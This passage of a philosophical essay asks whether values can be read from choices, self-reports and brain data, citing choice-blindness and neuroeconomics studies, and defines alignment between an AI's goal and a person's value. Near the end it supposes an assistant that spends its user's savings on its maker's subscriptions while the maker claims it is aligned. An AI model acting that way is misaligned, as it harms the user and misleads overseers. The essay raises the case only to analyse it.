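- the person misunderstands her options or their consequences, given the information she has;
- she would choose another of the available options if she understood them.

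Norma's choice is a mistake if she would take the red box after looking inside again. But if she likes pears more than apples, she was confused and still chose correctly. This definition avoids the circular reasoning that Bernheim finds in much of the literature, where economists identify mistakes by comparing choices with true preferences and identify true preferences from choices that aren't mistakes.

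After setting the mistakes aside, Bernheim counts option A as better for a person than option B if she never chooses B when A is available. The remaining choices may still conflict, and he doesn't try to resolve the conflict. If someone values an object at $3 to $5 depending on how the question is put, and she understands the question each time, the object is worth at least $3 and at most $5 to her. The same would apply to someone who values a mug at $3.12 as a chooser and $7.12 as a seller.

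Bernheim's caution comes partly from cases where a model that predicts a person's choices perfectly doesn't settle what is good for them. He imagines two economists, Norman and Norma, who agree that people pick the option with the highest value of a function s among those with a high enough value of another function, u. Norman thinks that u measures how good an option is and s how noticeable it is, so people take the most noticeable option that is good enough. Norma thinks that s measures how good an option is and u how noticeable it is, so people take the best of the options they notice. Their daughter Felicity thinks that s and u are two sets of preferences in conflict. All three predict the same choices but give different advice.

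Bernheim is similarly wary of "present bias", economists' common term for a tendency to favour immediate rewards over later ones, because it implies that the patient choices are the right ones. One could also say that people are happiest living in the moment and think too much when they plan ahead. He wonders whether economists who prefer the long view are "successful workaholics" who want everyone else to be more like them.

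Bernheim's framework still requires an economist to make assumptions about what counts as part of an option and what is only the setting. Suppose Norman orders a salad for next week's lunch if someone asks him just after he has eaten, and a sandwich if they ask when he is hungry. Bernheim would treat the time of asking as part of the setting, but he accepts that Norman might care about what he orders and when, as well as what he eats. He recommends assuming that Norman cares only about what he eats, because otherwise Norman's choices would be of little use to anyone who has to order for him.

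Bernheim also assumes that a person can't prefer an option they wouldn't choose in any setting, which brings him close to interpretivism. Suppose Norman never orders salad, and a colleague suggests that he really prefers it but always acts out of habit. Bernheim rejects this if there is no setting in which Norman would choose salad. Likewise, the woman at the canteen who usually takes cake can prefer salad only if she would choose it in some setting, perhaps when ordering in the morning. A realist will complain that Bernheim has simply ruled out a person whose habits always override their preferences.

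### Letting people correct themselves

Perhaps people can tell us which of their choices are mistakes. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, did so when he faced two choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais:

- $500,000 for certain, or a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing;
- an 11% chance of $500,000, or a 10% chance of $2.5 million.

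Like many people, Savage wanted the certain $500,000 in the first case and the chance of $2.5 million in the second. This breaks the independence axiom of his own theory, which says that mixing the same possibility into two options should not change which is better. In each case, both options include the same 89% chance of a particular outcome, and the two cases differ only in that outcome, which is $500,000 in the first and nothing in the second. On reflection, Savage reversed his second choice and said he had corrected an error. As Infante and colleagues point out, he could also have restored consistency by reversing the first choice instead.

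In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) gave a similar opportunity to 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. Participants first saw six axioms, drawn as simple rules with coloured circles standing for lotteries. For each rule, they decided whether to let it choose for them or to choose for themselves, knowing the decision could affect their pay. They then answered 33 questions about lotteries, many of which tend to make people break the axioms. Finally, they saw each conflict between their choices and a rule they had picked, and could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing.

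Some participants might follow any rule an experimenter showed them. To check for this, Nielsen and Rehbeck included the opposite of each axiom, such as a rule that if you prefer A to B and B to C, you should choose C over A. Participants picked the axioms about 85% of the time and their opposites about 10% of the time. But those who had picked an axiom broke it about as often as those who hadn't.

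They also ran a shorter online version, which focused on independence and its opposite, with 500 people. The table shows what people did about the conflicts.

| Rule in conflict with the choices | Number of conflicts | Left the conflict | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit the rule | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six axioms, laboratory | 468 | 37% | 13% | 47% | 3% |
| Their opposites, laboratory | 124 | 33% | 35% | 20% | 11% |
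| Independence, online | 471 | 40% | 24% | 31% | 5% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 216 | 41% | 22% | 31% | 6% |

The laboratory results support the view that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards, though the results vary a lot between axioms. Participants changed their choices in 79% of conflicts with the rule that one should choose the same way each time, but in only 29% of conflicts with the rule that one should take a lottery with better chances of larger prizes. Initially, 90% of participants had picked this second rule, more than any other. Nielsen and Rehbeck can't tell whether people had second thoughts about it or didn't see how it applied.

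The online results weaken the case for treating a changed choice as proof of a mistake. People changed their choices to fit independence 31% of the time, and they did the same for its opposite, which Nielsen and Rehbeck had designed to be unattractive. Inattention probably explains some of this. Participants who scored above average on a test of careful thinking didn't clearly side with the axiom either. They dropped independence in 30% of conflicts and changed their choices in 27%, while those who scored below average dropped it in 17% and changed their choices in 36%.

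Nielsen and Rehbeck assume that people's later choices are a better guide to what they want, because people have more information when they make them. This is usually reasonable, but it is an assumption about whose judgement counts. Nielsen and Rehbeck don't claim that breaking an axiom is always a mistake.

### Lotteries without the risk

Economists can also find mistakes by giving people a task with a right answer. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, asked people to value sets of 100 boxes. In one set, 90 boxes contain $25 and 10 are empty. As a lottery, the set pays the contents of one box opened at random, while as a "deterministic mirror" it pays the average of all the boxes, which is $22.50 for certain.

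Someone who values the lottery at $18 may simply dislike risk. But the mirror carries no risk, so someone who values it at $18 is undervaluing it by $4.50.

In the main experiment, run online, 184 participants each valued 12 lotteries and their 12 mirrors. With the lotteries, they undervalued likely gains and overvalued unlikely ones, did the reverse with losses, and gave losses more weight than gains of the same size. Economists often attribute this familiar pattern to unusual attitudes to risk and loss. But the pattern for likely and unlikely outcomes was about 97% as strong with the mirrors, and the extra weight on losses was about 80% as strong. People who showed the whole pattern strongly in one task tended to show it strongly in the other (a correlation of 0.62). Only 14% showed it with lotteries but not with mirrors.

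Oprea concludes that much of what looks like a preference about risk is a response to complexity. Working out what a set of boxes is worth takes effort, so people use a shortcut. If he is right, an assistant that tried to learn someone's attitude to risk from such choices would learn their shortcuts instead.

Critics object that many participants misunderstood the mirrors and took them for lotteries. If so, a low valuation might express a real dislike of a risk the participant wrongly thought she faced. Oprea had tried to prevent this misunderstanding with examples and comprehension questions. He also ran a version with 113 university students, who received more training and five times the incentives. In that version, the pattern for likely and unlikely outcomes was 82% as strong with the mirrors as with the lotteries, and the extra weight on losses was 54% as strong. So confusion or lack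 of effort may explain part of the result, but probably not all of it. A defender of the experiment can add that treating a certain sum as a gamble is the sort of shortcut people take when a description is complicated.

Even if every participant understood the mirrors, the results would show only that people make this error when there is no risk. Concluding that the same people are also mistaken about lotteries requires assuming that similar behaviour has the same cause in both tasks. The correlation makes this plausible for many participants, but some could both struggle with the boxes and dislike risk.

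### Finding a preference or assigning one

With these methods, an economist can discover that a woman thinks tails is due, that Norma has forgotten what is in the yellow box, or that someone will give up $4.50 for no reason. To infer a preference from these facts, the economist also needs a rule, such as that everyone wants more money or that informed choices take priority over uninformed ones. When nobody disputes the rule, applying it feels like discovering a preference, and a realist can say that the economist has discovered one.

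Infante and colleagues recommend being open about the rule where people do dispute it. They discuss a proposal for doctors who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose past survey answers about risky treatments are inconsistent. The doctors would estimate how the answers distort probabilities and exaggerate losses, remove both effects, and choose according to what is left. The proposal's designers see this as correcting errors. Infante and colleagues would accept it as "regularisation", or adjusting untidy data until they fit the model one wants to use. Similarly, an economist mapping unemployment might assign one address to a person with two homes because her map requires it, without thinking she has found out where the person truly lives.

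If the doctor is regularising, her model need not describe preferences that the patient had all along. Another doctor with a different model might choose another treatment without having misread the survey. An interpretivist can say that the patient really has the preferences one model assigns, but only if the rules of correct interpretation favour that model.

The economists' methods can establish whether Ella knows what a dinner costs, how long it will delay the flat, and how often she will give another. Suppose she knows all of this, still gives the dinners, and still says the next morning that she shouldn't have. Even if Hausman and Bernheim agreed about everything she does and believes, Hausman might count her regret as evidence that she prefers the flat, while Bernheim would accept both choices and leave their ranking open.

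## Whether self-reports and brain data settle what people value

Ella's choices, beliefs and predictions don't settle whether her dinners are a mistake. Two other kinds of evidence seem more direct. She could tell us what matters most to her, or neuroscientists could look for the answer in her brain.

Strictly speaking, her answers are more behaviour, so they do nothing to solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. An observer can learn from them only by assuming that people usually know what they value and say so. Nearly everyone assumes this, and psychologists have found a way to test part of it.

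### The wrong face

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked why the participant had picked it. Three times in each session, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

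Participants spotted 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) straight away. The figure rises to at most 26% if we include people who said afterwards that they had noticed something. People noticed more often when they could look at the faces for as long as they liked, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference.

After most of the other swaps, participants explained a choice they hadn't made. Some gave reasons that could only apply to the face they had rejected, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. Others described the face they had originally chosen, praising a smile when the woman in the photograph they were holding looked solemn. Raters found these explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real choices. Johansson and colleagues named the effect "choice blindness".

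A fluent, confident explanation of a choice is weak evidence that the speaker is describing what led to it, since people can just as easily give one for a choice they never made. This doesn't mean that people normally make up their reasons.

Most people don't care much about photographs of strangers, so for *Magic at the marketplace* (2010), Hall, Johansson and colleagues set up a stall in a Swedish supermarket. There, 180 shoppers tasted two jams, smelled two teas and picked a favourite of each. For one of the two products, the jars had a lid at both ends and a divider inside, so an experimenter could turn them over and serve the rejected sample as the favourite. Shoppers spotted about 14% of the swaps immediately, or about a third if we include those who reported a suspicion later or remarked that the sample seemed stronger or sweeter the second time. They detected fewer than half of the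 swaps even between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam, although shoppers generally said the samples were easy to tell apart. Shoppers who expected to take their favourite home were no more alert. With tea, they detected 20% of swaps, compared with 46% for shoppers who weren't expecting a gift.

Hall and colleagues accept that the effect has limits, since anyone would notice if they left their wedding with the wrong spouse. The effect is presumably weaker for Ella's flat and her friends than for jam, but stronger than for a spouse.

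### Noticing without saying so

Later experiments have reproduced choice blindness, but the share of swaps that people report varies widely. Pärnamets, Hall and Johansson (2015), in *Memory distortions resulting from a choice blindness task*, gave 37 students a computer version in which one possible answer was "I actually prefer the other face". The students chose this answer after 63% of swaps. When they missed a swap, they later recognised the faces about as well as usual, but they correctly said whether a face was the one they had chosen only 44% of the time, compared with 78% after ordinary trials. So they had looked at the faces properly and then lost track of which one they had picked.

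Perhaps people trust the experimenter more than their own memory. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* by interrupting a similar task with a fake error message. An actor playing a researcher then fixed the problem, either confidently or while admitting that he lacked the expertise. At the next swap, 44% of the participants who had met the incompetent researcher said they had chosen the other face, compared with 11% of those who had met the competent one. By the last swap the gap had narrowed to 30% against 15%, a difference that could be due to chance. Over the whole experiment, participants reported only about a fifth of the swaps. Marchant and colleagues also cite earlier work in which detection was 33% with ordinary questioning and 80% with a special interview technique.

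Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, doubt that people are blind to the swaps at all. In their first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs, with eight swaps each, and reported 56% of the swaps at the time. When the experimenters then revealed the trick and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs, participants identified 84%, with few false alarms. The ten participants who had never mentioned a swap during the task remembered as many as everyone else, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Participants' pupils, which widen with surprise, also widened after swaps they didn't report.

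This is good evidence that many people notice a swap and keep quiet. However, the participants were guessing which photograph had scored higher in a competition, so those who went along with a swap weren't accepting a false account of their own taste. A second experiment, on the attractiveness of faces, also found that people noticed swaps without reporting them. But in earlier work by the Swedish group, pupils widened only when people reported the swap, and the two results are hard to reconcile.

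The original figure of 13% therefore probably underestimates how often people notice. But this doesn't make their reports more trustworthy. Eight of the ten silent participants said they had given reasons for choosing the wrong pictures. Whether these participants were confused or just being polite, anyone who relied on their explanations would be misled about what they had chosen.

### Coming to like the wrong face

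Psychologists have long believed that choosing something makes people like it more, but Chen and Risen showed that the usual evidence for this can arise without any change in preference. In the standard experiment, people rate some items, choose between two that they rated similarly, and then rate everything again. The chosen item usually goes up and the rejected one down. If ratings are noisy measurements of a stable preference, the choice reveals which item someone liked more all along, and their second rating will tend to favour that item too. Chen and Risen had some people rate everything twice before choosing, and the second ratings had already moved towards the choice those people were about to make.

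Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, avoided this problem by manipulating what people believed they had chosen. Forty participants chose between pairs of faces and rated both faces out of 10 after each choice. They also explained their choice for six of the pairs, and in three of those six, the experimenters swapped the chosen face for the rejected one. Participants then chose again from the same pairs, without swaps, and finally rated every face on its own.

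| | No swap | Swap |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the same face the second time | 93% | 57% |
| Rating of the face first chosen minus rating of the other, soon after the choice | 1.49 | −0.35 |
| The same difference at the end | 1.2 | 0.2 |

These figures include the swaps that people noticed. When people didn't notice, they kept to their original choice only 44% of the time and otherwise picked the face they had first turned down. People with weak preferences are probably more likely to miss a swap, so the 44% figure may exaggerate the effect, and the comparison in the table is fairer.

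Participants had also spent longer looking at the rejected face after a swap, and familiarity can make a face more attractive. In a second experiment, some people therefore held the rejected photograph for ten seconds, knowing they had rejected it. They kept to their original choice 78% of the time, compared with 62% for people who were given the rejected photograph as if they had chosen it. Familiarity may explain some of the change, but apparently not all of it. Some participants could also have noticed the swap and tried to appear consistent, though they would have had to continue doing so when rating the faces one at a time.

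Johansson and colleagues favour self-perception theory, on which people find out what they like partly by observing what they do, much as they would with someone else. A participant believes that she chose the face in her hand, and infers that she must like it. Although she is wrong about what she chose, inferring that she likes the face can lead her to like it. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) report the reverse illusion, in which people rejected an outcome they wanted when they had reached it through an incorrect action. This too changed their later preferences.

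A realist might say that the participants never had a real preference between the faces. Johansson and colleagues think this reply goes too far. People kept to 93% of their choices when nobody tricked them, and in another study people detected only about half of the reversals in their answers on controversial moral issues. It would be odd to conclude that they had no opinion on the issues where they missed the reversal. But the 93% may be inflated, because in those trials too the experimenter had just confirmed the participant's choice and asked her to defend it, which could turn a slight leaning into a firm one.

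### Reports that create an interest

Dennett describes a more ordinary way in which people's statements affect what they want. In his example, a woman in a restaurant orders a two-egg mushroom omelette, some French bread and a half bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy. Without her words, nobody could attribute such a precise desire to her. She might have been happy with a less specific meal, but she had to be specific to get any lunch. Once she has ordered, she has an interest, as a person of her word, in getting exactly what she asked for. Dennett extends the example to a customer who orders baked beans and a waiter who asks how many beans the customer wants.

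Suppose somebody asks Ella what matters most to her, and she says "the flat". Her answer gives her a new reason to save, because she doesn't want to say one thing and do another. A similar wish for consistency may have influenced the people in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment who changed their choices to fit a rule they had picked, even an unattractive one. An AI system that asks people what they want may change what they want in the same way.

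Whether Ella is reporting a value or creating one depends on what she would have done if nobody had asked. Her answer is mostly a report if she had been saving money for years without telling anyone, and closer to a resolution if she had given the matter little thought. Even then, saying that she values the flat most doesn't immediately make it true, and she might find a week later that saying so has changed nothing. People's interpretations of themselves can cause them to value things, through memory and commitment, but those interpretations can also be wrong.

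### Neurons that track value

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies only to behaviour, so brain data might show what people value even though their choices and reports cannot. If the brain contained a quantity that worked like a reward function, and a separate process that used it to choose, neuroscientists could try to measure each directly.

The best-known candidate for such a quantity is in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. In 2006, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad published recordings of neurons there in monkeys that were choosing between juices. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value*, explain how the study worked. The researchers varied the amounts on offer to find out how much the monkeys valued each juice. For example, if a monkey is as likely to take one drop of grape juice as three drops of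 apple juice, a drop of grape is worth three drops of apple to it. They then looked for neurons whose activity matched these values, and found three types:

- "offer value" cells, which tracked the value of one of the two juices on offer;
- "chosen value" cells, which tracked the value of whichever juice the monkey took;
- "taste" cells, which tracked which juice it took.

The neurons' activity didn't depend on which side a juice appeared or which way the monkey had to move its eyes to get it, so it wasn't just preparation for a movement.

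Padoa-Schioppa and Assad later found that some of these neurons respond to an option the same way whatever the alternative. The Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007) compares this to valuing a steak equally whether the other dish is salmon or lobster. Such stable values would explain why people who prefer lobster to steak and steak to salmon usually prefer lobster to salmon.

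Recordings alone can't show that these neurons affect what an animal chooses, but other evidence suggests that the region does. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai report that people with damage there are more likely to make circular choices between foods, taking A over B, B over C and C over A. When Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues switched off a corresponding area in mice in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* (2020), the relative values of the juices changed erratically and the mice's choices became more variable. In *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (2022), weak electrical stimulation of the region in monkeys disrupted the comparison of values without changing the values of the offers.

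### Choosing without values

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, doubt that the brain normally chooses by giving each option a number on a common scale. Choices often don't require this. Someone choosing between an orange and a car only has to know whether she is thirsty or needs to get somewhere. Someone looking for a flat can compare the rents and then the neighbourhoods, without working out a total score for each.

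An animal or a machine can also learn what to do without learning what each option is worth. Hayden and Niv imagine four actions that produce 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. One standard learning method, the actor-critic model, adjusts how strongly the learner tends to take each action, and it may finish with strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0. The learner then always gets three drops, the most available. But the strengths don't show that the last action is as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first.

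People sometimes seem to learn in this way. In one experiment that Hayden and Niv describe, participants learned which of two options brought rewards more often, and which of two others brought punishments less often. When they later had to choose between the worse rewarding option and the better punishing one, they tended to take the punishing one. This would be strange if they had learned what each option is worth, but it makes sense if they had learned only which option to pick from each original pair.

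Hayden and Niv also read the recordings differently. Most neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex show no relation to value, and many of those that do respond to how an option compares with its alternatives. Some might be tracking which juice is on offer rather than how good it is. Hayden and Niv propose a test in which a monkey sees two cues that each promise 0.1 ml of juice. If the neurons use a common scale, they should respond to the pair as they do to a single cue for 0.2 ml. As far as Hayden and Niv knew in 2021, nobody had tried this.

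Padoa-Schioppa and Cai reply to the point about comparisons that the neurons adjust to the range of values on offer, so the same cells can deal with ice creams on one occasion and cars on another. The experiments that interfere with the region are also strong evidence that it contributes to choices between juices. But Hayden and Niv accept that the brain can calculate values when it has to, and it might do so during repeated choices between similar drinks. We have much less evidence that any neurons represent the values of a dinner with friends and a flat on the same scale.

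### What is the signal a signal of?

Even if neuroscientists agreed that the brain contains a value signal, they would need a rule for inferring what a person values from that signal. The woman described earlier usually orders salad in the morning but usually takes cake at the counter. If a scanner detected a signal that was higher for salad in the morning and for cake at lunchtime, and that predicted her choice every day, it still wouldn't show which choice was the lapse, because the signal would match both.

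We should expect this, because researchers find such signals by looking for activity that matches choices. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai write that any practical measure of value requires a choice. *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* points out that "subjective value" in this field refers to what someone chooses, not to how pleasant she consciously finds it.

Hayden and Niv call this the "neuroeconomic relativity problem". To show that some neurons track value and not merely preference, a researcher would need a case where the two differ and the neurons follow value. Researchers who measure value by preference can never find such a case, so if the two can differ, they need another way to say what value is. Hayden and Niv think they can differ, because drawing people's attention to an item can make them choose it more often without making it worth more. In research they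 cite, activity in the supposed value regions changed along with the preferences.

Suppose the scanner also detects a second signal, which favours salad at both times of day but has less influence at the counter. The second signal might show what the woman really values, while the first is temptation. Or the second might reflect a rule about dieting that she picked up from her mother, while the first reflects what she likes. Bernheim's Norman and Norma had the same disagreement about two mathematical functions, and finding both functions in someone's brain wouldn't settle it. Even the direction of a signal needs interpretation, since some neurons fire more as value rises and others fire less.

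Brain data can still rule out some accounts of what a person is doing. Animals that have eaten their fill of one food normally stop choosing it, and damage to the orbitofrontal cortex greatly weakens this effect. If recordings showed that the woman reached for the cake without any brain activity related to how it would taste, we would have good reason to call the choice a habit. That conclusion depends on the rule that choices made without regard to their outcomes don't express values, but few people would dispute it.

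A realist can correctly reply that all measurement depends on rules, so needing one doesn't by itself count against realism. A doctor needs a rule to get from a thermometer reading to a fever, and nobody thinks fevers depend on interpretation. But the doctor can check her rule against other signs of illness that nobody disputes. A neuroscientist would have to check hers against the woman's choices and reports, and the original disagreement was about how to interpret those.

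### Unstable, constructed or interpreted

People could draw at least three conclusions from experiments like these:

- Values are unstable, meaning that they change quickly or for trivial reasons.
- Values are constructed, meaning that people often have no value on some matter until a question or a choice prompts them to form one.
- Values are constituted by interpretation, as interpretivists hold.

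The face experiments support the claim that preferences are unstable, at least weak ones. But a preference can be unstable without depending on interpretation. Someone's blood sugar may rise and fall within an hour, and its level at any moment doesn't depend on how anyone interprets her. A realist can likewise say that a participant preferred one face before the swap and the other ten minutes later, and that both preferences were facts about her.

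Hayden and Niv trace the stronger claim, that values are constructed, to the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, who proposed that people work out a preference when asked rather than look up a stored one. This would explain why answers depend so much on the question. Johansson, Hall and Chater (2011), in *Preference Change through Choice*, cite a survey about the most important things in life. When people chose from a list, 61.5% picked preparing their children for life, but only 4.6% gave a similar answer in their own words. Some of the gap may come from people not bothering to mention the obvious. In other experiments, people consistently paid more to avoid worse pains, but the amount they paid to avoid a particular pain could double within minutes, depending on the other pains on offer and the money they had.

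If Lichtenstein and Slovic are right, there may be no fact about whether a shopper prefers ginger jam to lime until she tastes them. A realist can accept this by giving up only the idea that people have a ready-made preference for every question. A loaf of bread doesn't exist until someone bakes it, but then it exists whether or not anyone sees it. Similarly, the shopper's preference could come from a real process in her brain, which neuroscientists can study.

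Self-perception theory differs from interpretivism because it treats people's interpretations of themselves as a cause of their preferences, much as someone can talk herself into a good mood. For interpretivists, nobody has to actually interpret the person, and only a correct interpretation counts. When a participant first infers that she likes the face in her hand, an ideal interpreter who saw the card trick would say that she is mistaken. If she keeps choosing that face afterwards, the interpreter would say that she has come to like it.

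Interpretivism doesn't imply that values are unstable or constructed, either. Imagine a man who has visited his sister every Sunday for thirty years, whatever the weather. By Dennett's test he values her company, and he did long before anyone asked him about it. The experiments do affect how much indeterminacy an interpretivist should expect. If people's answers often change with the wording of a question, there will be more cases like Ella's, in which two interpretations do equally well.

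Getting from the experiments to interpretivism requires the further premise that there is nothing more to a preference than what the best possible observer could find out, which realists deny. Hall and colleagues conclude that there is "no Archimedean point from which to observe and measure preferences", meaning no neutral position outside all the particular ways of asking. Hayden and Niv's relativity problem suggests the same. If the premise is true, the lack of a neutral measurement may well mean that some questions about preferences have no answer.

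## What is compared when both sides are attributions

For an interpretivist, the relation Aligned(G_A, V_H) holds between two attributions. An interpretive scheme, or set of rules for interpretation, assigns a goal to the AI and a value to its principal, and the AI is aligned if the goal matches the value. Both attributions have to be correct, so just describing an AI and its principal in similar words doesn't make the AI aligned.

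Goals and values both rank outcomes, so one way to define a match is to compare the rankings:

- A goal g matches a value v over a range of situations if, in every one of them, whatever g ranks highest among the available outcomes is also what v ranks highest.

The range can include situations that never arise. The definition concerns what the AI aims at, so an AI that aims at the right outcome but misses it through ignorance still has a matching goal. Harmless differences of scale don't count as mismatches either, since they leave the same outcome ranked highest.

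The definition also doesn't require the AI to have a mind like its principal's. Chalmers (2025) suggests in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that a thermostat may have a goal, such as a temperature of 70 degrees, without having desires in the ordinary sense. Unlike a thermostat, a woman who values her health can use that value to criticise her own habits, but both can still have the same goal for the room's temperature.

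### One scheme for both sides

The comparison means little unless both attributions come from the same scheme, or from two schemes that an interpreter can translate into each other. Take the soldier who calls it loyal to carry out any order at all. He may value loyalty but misunderstand it, or he may simply value obedience. Suppose he corrects an AI assistant until it uses the word exactly as he does and tries to be "loyal" in everything. If an interpreter takes the word to mean loyalty in both cases, the soldier and the assistant share a value and a mistake. If the interpreter takes it to mean obedience in both cases, they also match. A mismatch appears only if the interpreter reads the soldier's word one way and the assistant's the other, and it then comes from the change in interpretation rather than from a difference between the two.

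Translation may not always be possible. Lewis wanted to describe Karl's beliefs and desires both in Karl's language and in ours. Chalmers adds that an AI might have attitudes that no sentence in either language expresses. Researchers would then need new notation to compare its goals with anyone's values.

One scheme can attribute different basic desires to different agents. Under Lewis's principles of humanity, the right attributions depend on the history of whoever is being interpreted. An AI's history may include a lot of training in which pleasing a grader was rewarded, so a basic desire to please graders is less strange to attribute to an AI than to a nurse.

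How strongly someone wants something is harder to compare. Suppose Ann and Bob want to exercise together. Ann prefers walking to running by 5 units and Bob prefers running by 1. Going by these numbers, they should walk. If an interpreter multiplies all of Bob's utilities by ten, he prefers running by 10 and they should run. Bob's choices can't settle which scale is right because, as the philosopher J. R. G. Williams (2023) explains in *Affect, desire and interpretation*, multiplying all of one person's utilities by a positive number leaves that person's choices just as well explained.

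A match between one AI and one person doesn't depend on this, because it only requires the same outcome to rank first for both. But an AI that books exercise for Ann and Bob together has to compare the strengths of their preferences. Williams proposes to set the scale by adding feelings to the evidence, such as how pleasant each of them finds a walk. This might work for two people, but it would be hard to apply to a person and an AI, since nobody knows whether AI systems feel anything.

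Davidson thinks interpreters already have a common scale. In *The Objectivity of Values* and a companion essay on comparing values between people, he argues that anyone who attributes desires to another person must use her own values to do so. A woman deciding which of two buyers wants her house more has interpreted both by her own standards, which gives her a basis for comparing them. *Transcendental Arguments and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* contends that Davidson's argument fails as first stated but that a reformulated version has some force against sceptics.

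### Cake, health and the lunch assistant

The woman at the canteen took cake on seven days out of ten and salad on the other three. Suppose an AI assistant happened to fetch her lunch only on the three days she picked salad, and brought her salad each time.

There are two natural accounts of the woman. She may value cake more than the health she would gain from salad, and have chosen salad on three days for a change. Or she may value her health, and have given in to temptation on seven days. There are also two natural accounts of the assistant. It may aim to give her what she picks, or what is healthy. All four accounts fit the record so far.

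| | She values cake | She values health and gives in to temptation |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant aims to give her what she picks | Aligned | Misaligned |
| The assistant aims to give her what is healthy | Misaligned | Aligned |

The verdicts depend on what an assistant would do on a day when she picks cake. An assistant that brings her the cake serves her well if she values cake, but helps her harm herself if she values health. One that brings salad instead overrides her in the first case and rescues her in the second.

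A realist thinks that the woman and the assistant are in one of the four cells. Even without knowing which, the realist can estimate the probability that the assistant is aligned. If the realist thinks it 70% likely that the woman values health, and independently 80% likely that the assistant aims to give her what she picks, that probability is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. An interpretivist can make the same calculation as long as better evidence might favour one account. But if the rules of correct interpretation favour neither account of the woman, there is no fact about whether she values health, so the 70% is not an estimate of anything.

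The easiest way to learn more about the assistant is to send it to the canteen on a day when she picks cake. If it comes back with cake, we can cross out the bottom row, but one of the remaining cells is marked "aligned" and the other "misaligned". An AI's goal can therefore be perfectly clear while it remains unclear whether the AI is aligned.

### Robust and partial matches

Call an interpretation admissible if it satisfies the evidence and the rules of correct interpretation as well as any other does. A pair is admissible if a single scheme could produce both of its members, which excludes reading the soldier's word one way and his assistant's another. Then:

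- An AI has a **robust match** with a person if the goal matches the value in every admissible pair.
- It has a **partial match** if they match in some admissible pairs but not all.
- It has no match if they match in none.

The soldier and his assistant have a robust match because their values are the same under both readings of "loyalty." The lunch assistant and the woman have only a partial match, and this would still be true if we knew that the assistant aimed to give her what she picks.

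Williams suggests a similar rule for desires when several interpretations are tied as best. A person has a desire if she has it on every correct interpretation, lacks it if she lacks it on every one, and otherwise it is indeterminate whether she has it. If we extend this rule to alignment, an AI with a robust match is aligned, an AI with no match is misaligned, and an AI with a partial match is neither.

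For a partial match, specifying the decisions over which it is robust is more useful than giving it a score, such as the share of admissible pairs that match. There is no obvious way to count interpretations, since rescaling the numbers in one of them produces endless variants. Brown and Jones disagree about whether Ella, who is saving for a flat, also values the dinners she gives. They agree that she wants to keep her home in the meantime, so an assistant that pays her rent on time can have a robust match with her over that decision. If the assistant's goal is to get her a flat as soon as possible, it has only a partial match with her over whether to move her to a cheap town far from her friends.

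### Could any AI count as aligned?

An assistant might spend its user's savings on subscriptions to its maker's other products. The maker could say that the assistant is aligned because the user values subscriptions most, and that he keeps trying to cancel them only because he is bad at getting what he wants. Armstrong and Mindermann's no-free-lunch theorem guarantees that an account like this can fit everything he does, just as their degenerate pairs fit any behaviour. The maker could also say that the assistant is trying to make the user rich but manages money badly.

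If interpreters could use any scheme they liked, they could call any AI aligned. They could also call any AI misaligned, by interpreting the user as hating whatever the AI aims at. Every AI would have a partial match with every person and no AI would have a robust one, so the word "aligned" would be useless.

Interpretivists don't allow this much freedom. Attributions to the user have to rest on evidence about the user, and by Byrne's argument they can't vary unless something about the user or his surroundings does. So the maker can't find out what the assistant is aiming at and then choose the user's values to suit it.

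The maker might still have chosen an absurd scheme in advance. Williams would reject such a scheme by requiring an interpretation to make the user as rational as possible. A user who wants subscriptions but keeps cancelling them is not choosing sensible means to his ends. The maker could answer that the user believes cancelling subscriptions is the best way to get more, but Williams also requires people's beliefs to be justified by their evidence.

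Williams's standard of rationality also covers basic desires. Like Lewis, he counts a basic desire for a saucer of mud as unreasonable, and he adds that desires should be in proportion. For example, he slightly prefers granary bread to white, and it would be irrational for that preference to be as strong as his preference for sitting in a warm room over being tortured to death. If an assistant bankrupted its user to improve his bread, nobody could defend it by claiming that he cares about bread that much, unless something about him supported the claim. The scheme can rule out this defence only because it includes assumptions about what is worth wanting, which some people may dispute.

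The claim that the assistant is hopeless with money must fit the evidence from inside its neural network. As Chalmers points out, Davidson's interpreter can observe only behaviour, while researchers can also examine a network's connections and activity. In one study he describes, researchers trained a network on lists of moves in the board game Othello and found patterns of activity that corresponded to the positions of the pieces. When they changed the pattern for a black piece to that for a white one, the network made moves that suited a white piece. If a similar change made the assistant believe that subscriptions earned its maker nothing, and it then stopped buying them, few people would still think it was trying to make the user rich. So far, researchers have applied such methods mostly to something like belief, and much less to goals.

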